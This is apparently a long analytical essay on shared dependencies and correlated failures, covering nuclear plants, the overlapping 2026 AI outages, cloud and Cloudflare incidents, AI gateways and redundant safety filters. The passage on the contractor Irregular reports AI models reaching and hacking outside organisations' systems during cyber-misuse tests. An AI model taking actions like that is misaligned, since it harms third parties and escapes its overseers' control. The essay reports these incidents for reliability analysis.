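Even if every document lists the dependencies, someone still has to compare the documents. In one of the Oak Ridge events, dated 1973, both redundant sets of reactor building coolers at Arkansas Nuclear 1 took their water from the same half of the service water system. A description of either set and its water supply could have been accurate, but only someone who read both descriptions would have noticed that the supply was the same.

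Even a complete record can become wrong when one party changes something later. The Arkansas site added a second reactor, but nobody changed the settings of a transformer that now had to support both. In September 1978 the first reactor shut down unexpectedly and its electrical load moved to that transformer, which overloaded, and both reactors lost outside power. Somebody had also wrongly set the second reactor's switches for an alternative power source, and its instruments then lost power. Murphy and colleagues record that this made the emergency cooling system switch to a different water source too early, and 50,000 gallons drained into a sump.

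A repair can have the same effect. In 1976, low voltage on the outside grid threatened safety equipment at the Millstone 2 nuclear reactor in Connecticut, so staff changed the settings that protected against low voltage. The new settings then disconnected safety equipment from the emergency power supply.

The evidence that divided responsibility causes these failures is circumstantial. Murphy and colleagues recorded how each failure spread and how people found it, but not which teams had designed or reviewed the parts. None of the accounts of the space station failure quotes an interface document, so the role of those documents is an inference. The NRC found that some interactions came from plain errors or from ignoring clear design requirements, and that older plants often had less guidance. Better coordination between teams might not have prevented those interactions.

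One figure suggests that the problem was not confined to a single supplier. Among plants that reported any interactions, the average for each of the four main reactor vendors was between two and about three and a half per plant. This is weak evidence because of how the survey counted events, but if a few badly designed products had caused the problem, the averages would probably have differed more.

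In the hospital assistant described earlier, the filters load their rules from the region where the first model provider runs. This shared dependency could arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose the clinical software team selects the model providers and the security team buys the filter. At first, the filter vendor stores its rules in a region that neither provider uses, but two years later it moves them to the first provider's region to save money. The filter's address, request format and speed stay the same, so the vendor may see no reason to tell the hospital, and the hospital sees no reason to update its interface document. An auditor who checked that document line by line against the running filter would find no mistakes, even though the loss of one region would now stop both the filter and the first provider.

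## Power, cooling and computing sites shared by AI providers

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages, and any two of the outages overlapped for at least an hour and a half. A customer using one of the three as its main provider and another as its fallback would have had problems with both at once. Two of the companies use the same computing sites in Memphis, Tennessee, and one of them blamed its outage on a problem there.

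### The outages of 3 September 2026

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Duration | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | about 17:00 | 3 h 30 min | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min | A routing error |

The Claude start time comes from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. All three services had problems for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16, but none was completely down the whole time. Anthropic's status updates, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), show that by 15:25 only two of its models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still had unusual error rates.

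OpenAI told WIRED that the routing error had made ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unavailable for some users. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the error was fixed at about 15:17, but a second period of errors followed. OpenAI did not say in its statement to the press whether the routing error also caused the second period.

SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI, makes Grok. According to Xinhua, the outage affected both the US East and US West services that Grok offers developers. A developer who used one as the backup for the other had no protection against the fault, which the company said was at a single centre.

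No source found so far confirms that the three outages had a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them or describing the fault. No later post-mortem from SpaceXAI or Anthropic has turned up, though OpenAI marks its own status entry "Write-up published".

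A shared cloud or network company was the first suspect. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said it was operating normally. As CircleID points out, the cause could still have been a shared supplier whose faults don't appear on public status pages. Some reports listed Google's Gemini as a fourth affected service, but Google had acknowledged no incident.

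### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

SpaceXAI has two large data centres in Memphis, and most coverage of the outage mentioned only the smaller one, Colossus 1. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that site's capacity, about 340 megawatts of computing equipment. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reports that SpaceX rented out the whole site after technical problems using it for Grok, including delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and two other sites.

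The larger site has about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users: SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding tools.

If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, a fault confined to that building should not have stopped Grok. The outage more likely hit Colossus 2 or something both sites need, though SpaceXAI has not said which. The relevant link between the two companies may therefore be Anthropic's less publicised use of Colossus 2 rather than the widely reported lease.

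Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 don't appear to share much power or cooling equipment. Colossus 1 has its own electrical substations and cooling towers, while Colossus 2 has air-cooled equipment and gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. They may still share the local grid or network links.

The reliability of SpaceX's sites in Tennessee and Mississippi was already in question. Shopifreaks' *SpaceX replaces AI data center leaders with rocket executives* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that they ran for months without backup cooling or power after a rushed build. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, and it doesn't establish that the backups were still missing on 3 September.

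The apology to "compute partners" doesn't prove that Anthropic was among them either, since *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai, 2026) describes computing deals between SpaceX and several other companies, including Google and Cursor.

### A shared site or a rush of users

A shared site could explain why Claude and Grok failed within seven minutes of each other. Claude recovered about 45 minutes before Grok, which is consistent with a shared site because Anthropic also rents computers from other companies and could have moved work to them. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), it ended an outage in March 2026 in a similar way, by moving the affected work to healthy equipment. Claude's gradual recovery, model by model, would also make sense if Anthropic had lost part of its capacity and was reallocating the rest.

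Some evidence points the other way. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned an outside supplier to WIRED, although both have blamed suppliers for other outages. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History*, which collects the company's status updates, shows that Anthropic attributed a fault on 28 August to "an upstream cloud provider". OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic protections against attack then caused a second wave of disruption. That Anthropic didn't mention a supplier on 3 September is therefore mild evidence that the fault was its own. Claude's errors also started slightly before Grok's, but companies often estimate these start times, so a gap of seven minutes in either direction means little.

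A shared site is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's problems, because Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as a user of either Memphis site and the problems began 73 minutes after Grok's.

That delay fits a cascade better. ITPro relays a theory from social media that people who could not reach Grok or Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. People do switch services. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all became busier during an earlier ChatGPT outage. But OpenAI blamed this ChatGPT outage on routing, not load. A surge of traffic could in principle expose a routing fault, and OpenAI could check by looking for unusual growth in requests between 13:23 and 14:43. A cascade would not easily explain why Claude and Grok failed at almost the same time.

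### How often chance alone would do it

The remaining explanation is coincidence, and it is possible to estimate how rare that would be. Suppose that each of three services fails λ times a year, independently of the others, and that each failure lasts d years. Each service is then down for a fraction λd of the time, and any two are down together for (λd)² of the time. A particular service will fail during such a period λ × (λd)² times a year. Any of the three may be the last to fail, so the number of triple overlaps a year is

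3λ³d²

With d = 2 hours (0.000228 years), this gives one triple overlap in about 800 years if each service has 20 incidents a year, and one in about 6 years if each has 100. Five times as many incidents make the overlap 125 times as frequent.

The status pages suggest that even 100 incidents a year is too low for two of the services. Pingoru's *ChatGPT Outage History* shows 118 incidents from April to 25 October 2026, or about 210 a year. Its *Claude.ai Outage History* shows 199 over the same period, or about 350 a year. Of the incidents Pingoru lists individually, half the ChatGPT ones lasted less than about 2.7 hours and half the Claude ones less than about an hour, so two hours is a reasonable duration to assume for both.

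There is no usable incident count for Grok. IsDown's *Grok vs OpenAI* recorded no Grok incidents in 90 days, and its *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) recorded none for xAI that month. Yet International Business Times' *Grok Service Outages Spark Frustration in 2026* (2026) describes repeated user complaints while the official page showed high uptime. The table therefore uses two assumed values for Grok. When the rates differ, their product replaces λ³.

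| Basis | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok (assumed for status counts) | One triple overlap in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, low | 20 | 20 | 20 | 800 years |
| Illustration, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 years |
| Status counts, April–October | 210 | 350 | 20 | 4 years |
| Status counts, April–October | 210 | 350 | 100 | 10 months |
| Status counts, September–October | 220 | 120 | 20 | 12 years |
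| Status counts, September–October | 220 | 120 | 100 | 2.4 years |

These counts could be too high or too low. About a third of the ChatGPT incidents that Pingoru lists individually affected a single feature, such as image generation or file uploads. Counting all of OpenAI's products would be worse, since Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* includes faults in billing, advertising and customer support. But Pingoru's list also omits Anthropic's main incident of 3 September, so it has probably missed others. Keeping only incidents labelled "major" wouldn't fix this, because it would exclude the ChatGPT outage of 3 September, which is labelled "minor".

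Incidents are also more common at some hours than others, whereas the formula assumes they are equally likely at any hour. Of the 25 ChatGPT incidents listed individually, 15 began between 12:00 and 18:00 UTC, when it is morning or early afternoon across most of the United States. Of the 25 Claude incidents, 11 began in that same period and none began between midnight and 06:00 UTC. Demand is high during US working hours, and engineers are more likely to be making changes to systems.

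Incidents that cluster at the same time of day overlap more often, even if the providers share no equipment. If every incident fell within the same quarter of the day, triple overlaps would be 16 times as frequent. The actual clustering is weaker, and if Grok's incidents follow a daily pattern like either of the others, triple overlaps would be two to three times as frequent as the table shows. The outages of 3 September all began within those busy six hours, so their timing is weaker evidence of a common cause than it first appears.

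The method can be checked against overlapping outages at two services. For two services, the formula 2λ₁λ₂d predicts about two overlaps between ChatGPT and Claude in three weeks at the April–October rates. There were two, on 27 July and 13 August, in the three weeks that both lists cover (23 July to 13 August). This sample is too small to rule out shared causes, but the two services are clearly down at the same time fairly often without making headlines.

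The outages can also be explained without a three-way coincidence. If a fault in Memphis stopped both Claude and Grok, which were down together for 2 hours and 46 minutes, a new, unrelated ChatGPT incident in that time would have been unlikely but not extraordinary. The chance is about 7% at ChatGPT's average incident rate, or 16% at its usual rate for those hours. Excluding incidents that affected a single feature reduces the 16% to about 8%.

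Coincidence is a weaker explanation for the Claude and Grok outages. For any given Grok outage, an unrelated Claude incident would have between about a 1 in 300 and a 1 in 60 chance of starting within seven minutes of it, depending on which incident rate applies and how much the incidents cluster. A shared site is the best available explanation for these two outages, given those odds and Anthropic's known use of the Memphis sites. For the ChatGPT outage, the most plausible explanation is an unrelated fault, perhaps made worse by extra traffic. A detailed account from SpaceXAI or Anthropic could still overturn both conclusions.

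### Cloud zones that fail together

Systems hosted by a single cloud company can also share power, cooling or computing sites, although customers have usually paid to keep them separate. Cloud companies divide most regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with power, cooling and network connections that are supposed to be separate. A customer might run a copy of its gateway in each of two zones, expecting a local fault to stop only one copy.

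On 29–30 May 2026, a fault in Azure's West US 2 region reportedly affected two zones. According to Control Plane, a company that tracks cloud outages, lightning caused voltage fluctuations that disrupted the cooling, temperatures rose, and equipment in both zones had to shut down (Financial Express, 2026). The incident lasted 22 hours and 6 minutes. Financial Express cautions that this explanation is Control Plane's, not Microsoft's.

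A brief power disturbance can have long effects because cooling equipment is often less protected than computers. Data centres normally have batteries that carry the computers through a dip in voltage, but large chillers often have no such backup and may need some time to restart. Meanwhile, the computers keep producing heat, and if the temperature gets too high, they have to stop even though their own power supply is fine.

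Control Plane's account is consistent with at least three arrangements. Both zones might use one cooling plant. They might have separate plants that draw on the same part of the electricity grid. Or the storm might be their only connection, and their chillers might be set to trip at the same voltage. The remedies would be separate cooling, separate grid connections and different chiller settings, respectively, but customers seldom get enough detail to tell which applies.

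The failure at Google Cloud's London region on 19–20 October 2026 began in one of the region's three zones. According to Google's incident report, as recounted in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), a fault in an underground cable cut the main electricity supply to the data centre. Batteries took over, and emergency generators should have replaced them before they ran down. The generators could not do so because someone had misconfigured the industrial controller that manages the switch, so it did not check both the voltage and the position of the circuit breakers. The disruption lasted about six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals.

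On paper, the London site had three sources of power: the grid, the batteries and the generators. In any outage longer than the battery life, however, the batteries and generators both depended on one controller. That controller was misconfigured before the cable failed, which makes the misconfiguration the kind of unnoticed failure that European electricity companies include when they apply the single-failure criterion to reactors. A test that disconnected the grid supply probably would have revealed it, but starting the generators by hand might not have.

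A customer with gateways in two London zones should have kept one of them running. But if the second zone had used the same controller settings, a power cut across London could have stopped both. A cable fault in the first zone would not have exposed the problem in the second.

Moving the second gateway to another region removes most of these risks, but not all. Financial Express reported that drone strikes damaged AWS facilities in two separate regions, in the United Arab Emirates from 1 March 2026 and in Bahrain from 2 March. AWS declared that neither region could reliably support customers' applications, and Control Plane reported that some data stored only in those regions could not be restored. A company with its main system in one region and its backup in the other could have lost both, even though they shared no power supply, cooling plant or building.

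## Software services and contractors shared across vendors

Two AI vendors with separate buildings and power supplies can still go down at the same time if both rely on the same software service. Sharing a service usually makes sense for each vendor, because a specialist can often run it more reliably than the vendor could. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) gives a similar reason for sharing inside Cloudflare, where many products use one storage service so that each team doesn't have to build its own.

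### What a request needs on its way to a model

A request to a model usually depends on several of these services:

| Service | What the request needs from it | What happens when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Proof of who or what is making the request | People cannot sign in, and software loses access as its credentials expire |
| Name lookup (DNS) | The numerical address that matches the provider's web name | Software that hasn't saved the address cannot connect, even if the provider is running |
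| Content delivery network | A path from the user to the provider's servers, often with checks for attacks and bots | Users see errors even if the model is healthy |
| Configuration store | Current settings, such as which server runs which model | Services that have saved copies of the settings continue, and the others fail |
| Gateway | A choice of provider and the credentials to use it | The application cannot reach any provider through it |

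These services also depend on one another. When Cloudflare's storage failed in June 2025, most of its DNS lookups kept working, but those governed by rules about the user's identity failed because the lookup service could not identify the user.

The effects of a failure may be delayed. An identity service usually issues a token, a temporary credential that works until it expires. Suppose a customer's software uses one-hour tokens for its main provider and 24-hour tokens for its fallback, all from the same identity service, and renews each token only when it expires. A two-hour outage of the identity service will cut off access to the main provider, but the fallback's token has only about a 1 in 12 chance of expiring during the outage. The customer could see the fallback take over in several such outages and conclude that the two providers are independent, even though an outage lasting a full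 day would cut off access to both.

Some AI vendors let users sign in through another AI vendor's service. For about an hour in June 2026, users could not sign in to OpenAI's services with Microsoft personal accounts, according to IsDown's *Users unable to sign in using Microsoft personal accounts* (2026). The notice gives no cause, so the fault could have been at either company.

### Cloudflare's outage of 12 June 2025

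The storage service that failed, Workers KV, holds small items of data such as settings and login information. Cloudflare calls it "coreless" because it runs independently in each of the company's locations, which should mean it has no single point of failure. But a location without a saved copy of an item had to fetch it from a central store, and part of that store ran on another company's cloud. When that cloud failed on 12 June, about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and the outage lasted nearly two and a half hours.

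Hartman and Desai do not name the other company. CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* identifies it as Google Cloud. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring firm, also traces the failures to Google Cloud.

The post-mortem lists more than 20 affected products, including these:

| Cloudflare product | What it needed from Workers KV | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Users' identities and the rules for access | Every identity-based login failed |
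| Gateway, which filters a company's internet traffic | Information about users and their devices | Users of its proxy could not connect |
| Workers AI, which runs AI models | Settings and routing information | Every request to a model failed |
| AI Gateway, which routes requests to AI providers | Customers' settings and its own | Errors peaked at 97% of requests |

Access and Gateway failed closed, as Cloudflare intended. Staff switched off some checks in Turnstile, which tests whether a website's visitors are human, so that visitors could get through. While those checks were off, someone could reuse a valid token, which might have helped an attacker.

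Customers could sign in to Cloudflare's control panel with a password, a Google account or their company's single sign-on system, but all three methods depended on Workers KV. Google sign-in used it directly, while passwords required Turnstile and single sign-on required Access, both of which needed Workers KV. When Workers KV failed, all three methods failed. Cloudflare's API kept working, so customers who already had API credentials could still change their settings.

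Cloudflare's WARP software sends a device's traffic through Cloudflare's network. The emergency override that normally lets users disconnect failed because it also needed Workers KV.

### How the dependency on one cloud arose

Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Workers KV launched in 2018 with two outside storage providers and wrote each item to both, so that if one failed, the other could answer. But keeping the two copies consistent was difficult, and the providers had different limits and faults. Earlier in 2025, Cloudflare dropped one provider while it built its own storage. It knew this increased the risk but expected the arrangement to be temporary.

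When the remaining provider failed, Cloudflare could not simply switch back to the old one because it had removed the equipment for running both and the code no longer worked properly. Cloudflare's engineers knew about the dependency, so it was hidden only from customers who had not heard about the change. A customer who asked in 2024 how many storage providers Cloudflare used could have been correctly told two, but that answer was out of date by June 2025.

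CRN reports that Google listed its Vertex AI service among the products affected that day, along with its identity, name lookup and storage services. A customer that used a model on Vertex AI and kept Workers AI as its fallback, or the reverse, could therefore have lost both models.

The dependency ran in only one direction, because a fault confined to Cloudflare would not have stopped Vertex AI. Using both services still protected the customer against faults that affected Vertex AI but not the storage Cloudflare used. But the fallback was useless in a Google outage broad enough to affect both. The customer had a contract with Google for Vertex AI, but Google was Cloudflare's subcontractor for Workers AI, so neither contract had to mention the connection.

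A Cloudflare team first noticed a problem at 17:52 UTC, and by 18:06 staff had recognised that several separate incidents had one cause. Google's first public notice appeared at 18:46, according to CRN. For nearly an hour, a customer watching Google's status page would have had no sign that the Cloudflare and Google failures were related.

Cloudflare has since added its own database as a second store for Workers KV. The database also supports two of its other storage products, R2 and Durable Objects. Robinson and Trautmann write that the company wants to stop using outside storage for Workers KV. That would protect it from another Google outage, but would also make more of Cloudflare's products depend on one kind of database. The company has divided the data among several database clusters, each with three copies, which should contain a hardware fault but not necessarily a bug that affected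 every cluster.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's next major failure began in the software that handles traffic for its customers' websites, so better storage could not have prevented it. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file that helps the company recognise bots. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes. The software could hold 200 entries and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, it crashed.

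Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. Workers KV and Access failed again, this time because they relied on the same traffic software. Their error rates fell after engineers let Workers KV bypass it at about 13:05. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of the traffic software to a newer one, so both were running. The newer version returned errors. The older one kept passing requests but gave every visitor the score of a likely bot, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. The two versions were not independent, because both read the same faulty file. A simple check for error messages would have caught only the newer version's failure.

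Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time, although it ran on another company's equipment and did not depend on Cloudflare. This was a coincidence, but it led some engineers to suspect an attack on both. The main failure came and went at first, because only part of the database had the new permissions and some of the files were still good. This also made an attack seem plausible.

Claude's website had problems during the same period. Anthropic blamed an unnamed "third-party vendor" in updates copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025). If the times are in UTC, Anthropic was investigating by 12:03 and declared the incident over at 15:20, which fits Cloudflare's timeline well. Anthropic announced a fix at 12:20, almost two hours before it confirmed that the vendor was responsible. One of Cloudflare's temporary recoveries may have made that fix appear to work.

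The notice lists only claude.ai, the chat website, as affected, so software that called Anthropic's models directly may have continued to work. Outside measurements are also consistent with a fault between users and the models. ThousandEyes (2025) found that websites using Cloudflare could still be reached over the network but returned errors when Cloudflare tried to check whether a visitor was a bot.

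### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November 2026

A service outage can also stop an AI product by cutting the model off from the data it needs. ChatGPT and Claude both offer connectors that let the assistant search a user's Microsoft email and calendar. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, became unavailable to most of its users, and the connectors in both products started to fail.

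According to CNA's *Microsoft 365, Outlook down for thousands of US users, Downdetector shows*, OpenAI said new connections to Microsoft might not work, and Anthropic blamed an "upstream provider". IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that Claude's mail, calendar and search tools returned errors for many requests. Both companies described faults in the connectors rather than the models.

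A customer could therefore have switched from ChatGPT to Claude and still been unable to search its email. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, was not a reliable alternative, because some of its features also needed Exchange Online. All three would still have answered general questions, so a test limited to those would have missed the failure.

The same can happen with other connected services. In a July 2026 notice reproduced by IsDown (2026), OpenAI blamed errors in ChatGPT's GitHub connector on a wider outage at GitHub, where programmers store code.

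A defect in the servers that receive connections to Exchange Online caused the Microsoft outage. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July with a software fix, and it caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Under certain loads, however, tasks inside the servers queued for the same resource until the servers stopped responding. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on less powerful machines, where the problem was milder.

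A backup for Microsoft's Teams chat service helped to trigger the outage. Teams normally used a separate gateway system, but at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a network fault made it switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. The switch protected Teams from the network fault but left the two services sharing a gateway.

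About 15 hours later, traffic in North America reached its daily peak while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Servers began to fail, and the system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. When North America ran out of capacity, the traffic moved to other regions and spread the problem worldwide. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the period of impact as just under 24 hours.

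In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says that the extra Teams traffic, the missing capacity and the daily peak would not together have caused a disruption without the defect. This is plausible, since the company had planned for all three. But the defect had also been harmless for months until those conditions coincided. Testing the new software under ordinary traffic, or the Teams backup on its own, might not have revealed the danger.

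Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before the outage, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The later explanation is probably more accurate, because Microsoft gave the first one within days of the outage.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could move to a second gateway system, but Exchange Online could not leave the faulty one. Having many servers helped much less because they all had the same defect, and restarted servers failed again when the waiting traffic reached them.

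### Gateways as shared elements

A gateway for AI models creates the same kind of dependency on a smaller scale. Cloudflare's AI Gateway can route an application's requests to several model providers. During the June 2025 outage, a customer using it to switch between two providers would have lost access to both for most requests, even though both providers were working.

A gateway can still be worth adding, but to reduce downtime it has to be more reliable than a single provider. The earlier formula for a shared identity service also applies here. If one provider is down for a fraction p of the time, adding a gateway and a second, independent provider reduces downtime only if the gateway is down for a fraction less than p/(1 + p), which is almost the same as p when p is small.

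With p = 0.01, a single provider is down for about 88 hours a year. If the gateway's only downtime were one outage as long as Cloudflare's in June 2025, a customer using the gateway would have about 3.3 hours of downtime in total. But if each provider were down for only two hours a year, the same gateway outage would give the customer more downtime than using a single provider directly. A gateway therefore offers less protection as providers become more reliable.

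A second copy of the gateway protects against a broken machine, but it may not protect against an incorrect setting, an expired credential or a software bug, because customers often copy all three from the first gateway. Customers can also let the application call one provider directly in an emergency. This route needs its own credentials and a recent test. It would also bypass any spending limits and safety filters in the gateway, so the customer must decide in advance whether to accept unchecked answers.

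A customer that runs the gateway on its own computers doesn't depend on a gateway vendor, but it still depends on the people who write the software. Attackers reportedly compromised the software package for the LiteLLM gateway in March 2026. A tampered version affects every customer that installs it, and a gateway normally holds the customer's credentials for all its model providers. The customer may have to cancel all those credentials at once, which would cut off both the main provider and the fallback even though neither had failed.

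Updating one copy of a gateway a few days before the other would give staff a chance to notice tampering or an obvious bug. It would not help with a defect like Microsoft's, which caused no visible problem for more than three months.

A fallback can also be a second route to the same model. In June 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat failed for people who had set it to use Anthropic's Claude Opus model because too many requests overwhelmed the supporting equipment, according to a machine-written summary in IsDown's *Users may have received no response when prompting Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2026). The summary does not establish whether Anthropic's own customers also had problems. But a company that planned to use Copilot whenever Claude was unavailable would have needed to check which model Copilot was set to use.

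### One contractor testing four companies' models

AI companies also share contractors, and a fault at a shared contractor may weaken a safeguard without interrupting any service. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests whether people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of outside organisations during its tests.

Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that three of the companies each said the test environment had internet access it was not supposed to have. Irregular confirmed that Meta's incident involved the same problem with the environment as Anthropic's. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regarded the cases at all four companies as a single issue.

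The companies disagree about who was responsible. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its evaluation partner, which suggests that both sides had some part in it. OpenAI also referred to a misconfiguration. Griffin and Metz cite only an unnamed source for the claim that OpenAI's models were taking the same test as Anthropic's. Irregular's later statement supports that claim, but Irregular has an interest in presenting four incidents as one mistake.

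The public statements do not make clear what "one issue" means. All four companies might have used one environment with one incorrect setting, Irregular might have copied the setting into separate environments, or each company might have misunderstood the same instructions. Correcting a single setting would be enough in the first case, but the second would require checking every copy and the third would require clearer instructions. Irregular told Bloomberg that there were no open issues and that it was preparing a paper on running such tests securely.

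Anthropic had told its model that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. This statement only described what Anthropic believed about the environment, so it added no protection, and it was wrong as soon as the environment was connected. Trying to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment before each test could have revealed the problem without settling which company was responsible for preventing it.

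If Irregular is right, the four incidents show that one contractor's arrangements could affect four competitors at once. They are weaker evidence about the industry than they seem, because they don't show that four companies independently failed to isolate their tests. The Oak Ridge survey includes a similar case, in which five reactors reported a single Westinghouse design flaw.

Irregular was also the first to be able to see the connection, because it worked with all of the companies, while each company knew about its own tests. Irregular told them about the problem in late July. The companies then disclosed their incidents separately over about seven weeks, with Google last. Until Google's disclosure, anyone comparing only the companies' announcements would have had an incomplete list of who was affected.

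## Different vendors' models that make the same mistakes

Two safety filters can run on separate computers, come from separate vendors and share no contractor, yet let the same harmful request through. Both filters are still running, so no status page will show a fault. Software engineers met this problem decades before language models, when they tried to back up one program with another, as is done with pumps.

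### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming has several people write the same program separately, then runs all the versions at once and takes the majority answer. It works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the program in Pascal from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before running on a million random ones. A version failed a case if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

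Knight and Leveson measured how often each version failed, then calculated how many of the million cases would make two or more versions fail if the failures were independent. The actual number was higher, and they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The experiment covered only one programming problem, but it showed that programmers who work separately can still make related mistakes.

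### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

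E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. If difficulty varies at all, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though their developers never communicated.

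The same calculation applies to two safety filters. Suppose that each misses 2.5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and that their misses are independent within each group:

| Harmful requests | Share of the total | Each filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2.5% | 0.0625% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each filter misses 10% overall, so multiplying the two rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 1%. The true rate is more than three times as high, and nearly all the joint misses are hard cases. The correlation between the two filters' misses is 0.25, where 0 means no association and 1 means they miss exactly the same requests. An analyst using the beta factor model would need a beta of about 0.27 to get the same joint miss rate.

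A third filter of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate to about 1.3%, compared with 0.1% for three independent filters. The miss rate also depends on who sends the requests. If an attacker learns to send only hard ones, the original pair misses 16% of them.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

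E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the second filter still finds 20% of requests hard, but none of them are hard for the first. Each filter still misses 10% of requests, but they both miss the same request only about 0.44% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, calls this outcome theoretically possible. The customer has to measure whether any two real filters achieve it.

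### The experiment repeated with AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs largely by themselves. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 programs. Of these, 12 never produced the required file, five crashed and four gave wrong answers in the 200 initial tests. The other 48 ran on a million random cases.

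Most of the programs were very good, and 27 made no errors. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, where about 115 would have been expected if their failures had been independent.

One geometric mistake caused most of the joint failures. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them can be enormous. Ron and colleagues note that a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, also caused most of the human programmers' joint failures.

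Changing the agent system made little difference. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same cases in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent system and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. Some of the remaining failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Better models might not prevent these failures, because every program has to work from the same text.

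Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 cases. Without it, the average for single programs is about 173. The worst groups still failed 419 cases, because at least two of their members made the same mistake.

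These results come from one specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language, so the exact counts would probably change in a second run. They also concern programs that people can test before use. A model that answers questions or judges requests directly may fail in other ways.

### When all 67 models are wrong

Models from different vendors can all get the same question wrong, so a customer who uses several cannot count on at least one being right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that every model attempted. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore have been right on more than 94.8% of those problems.

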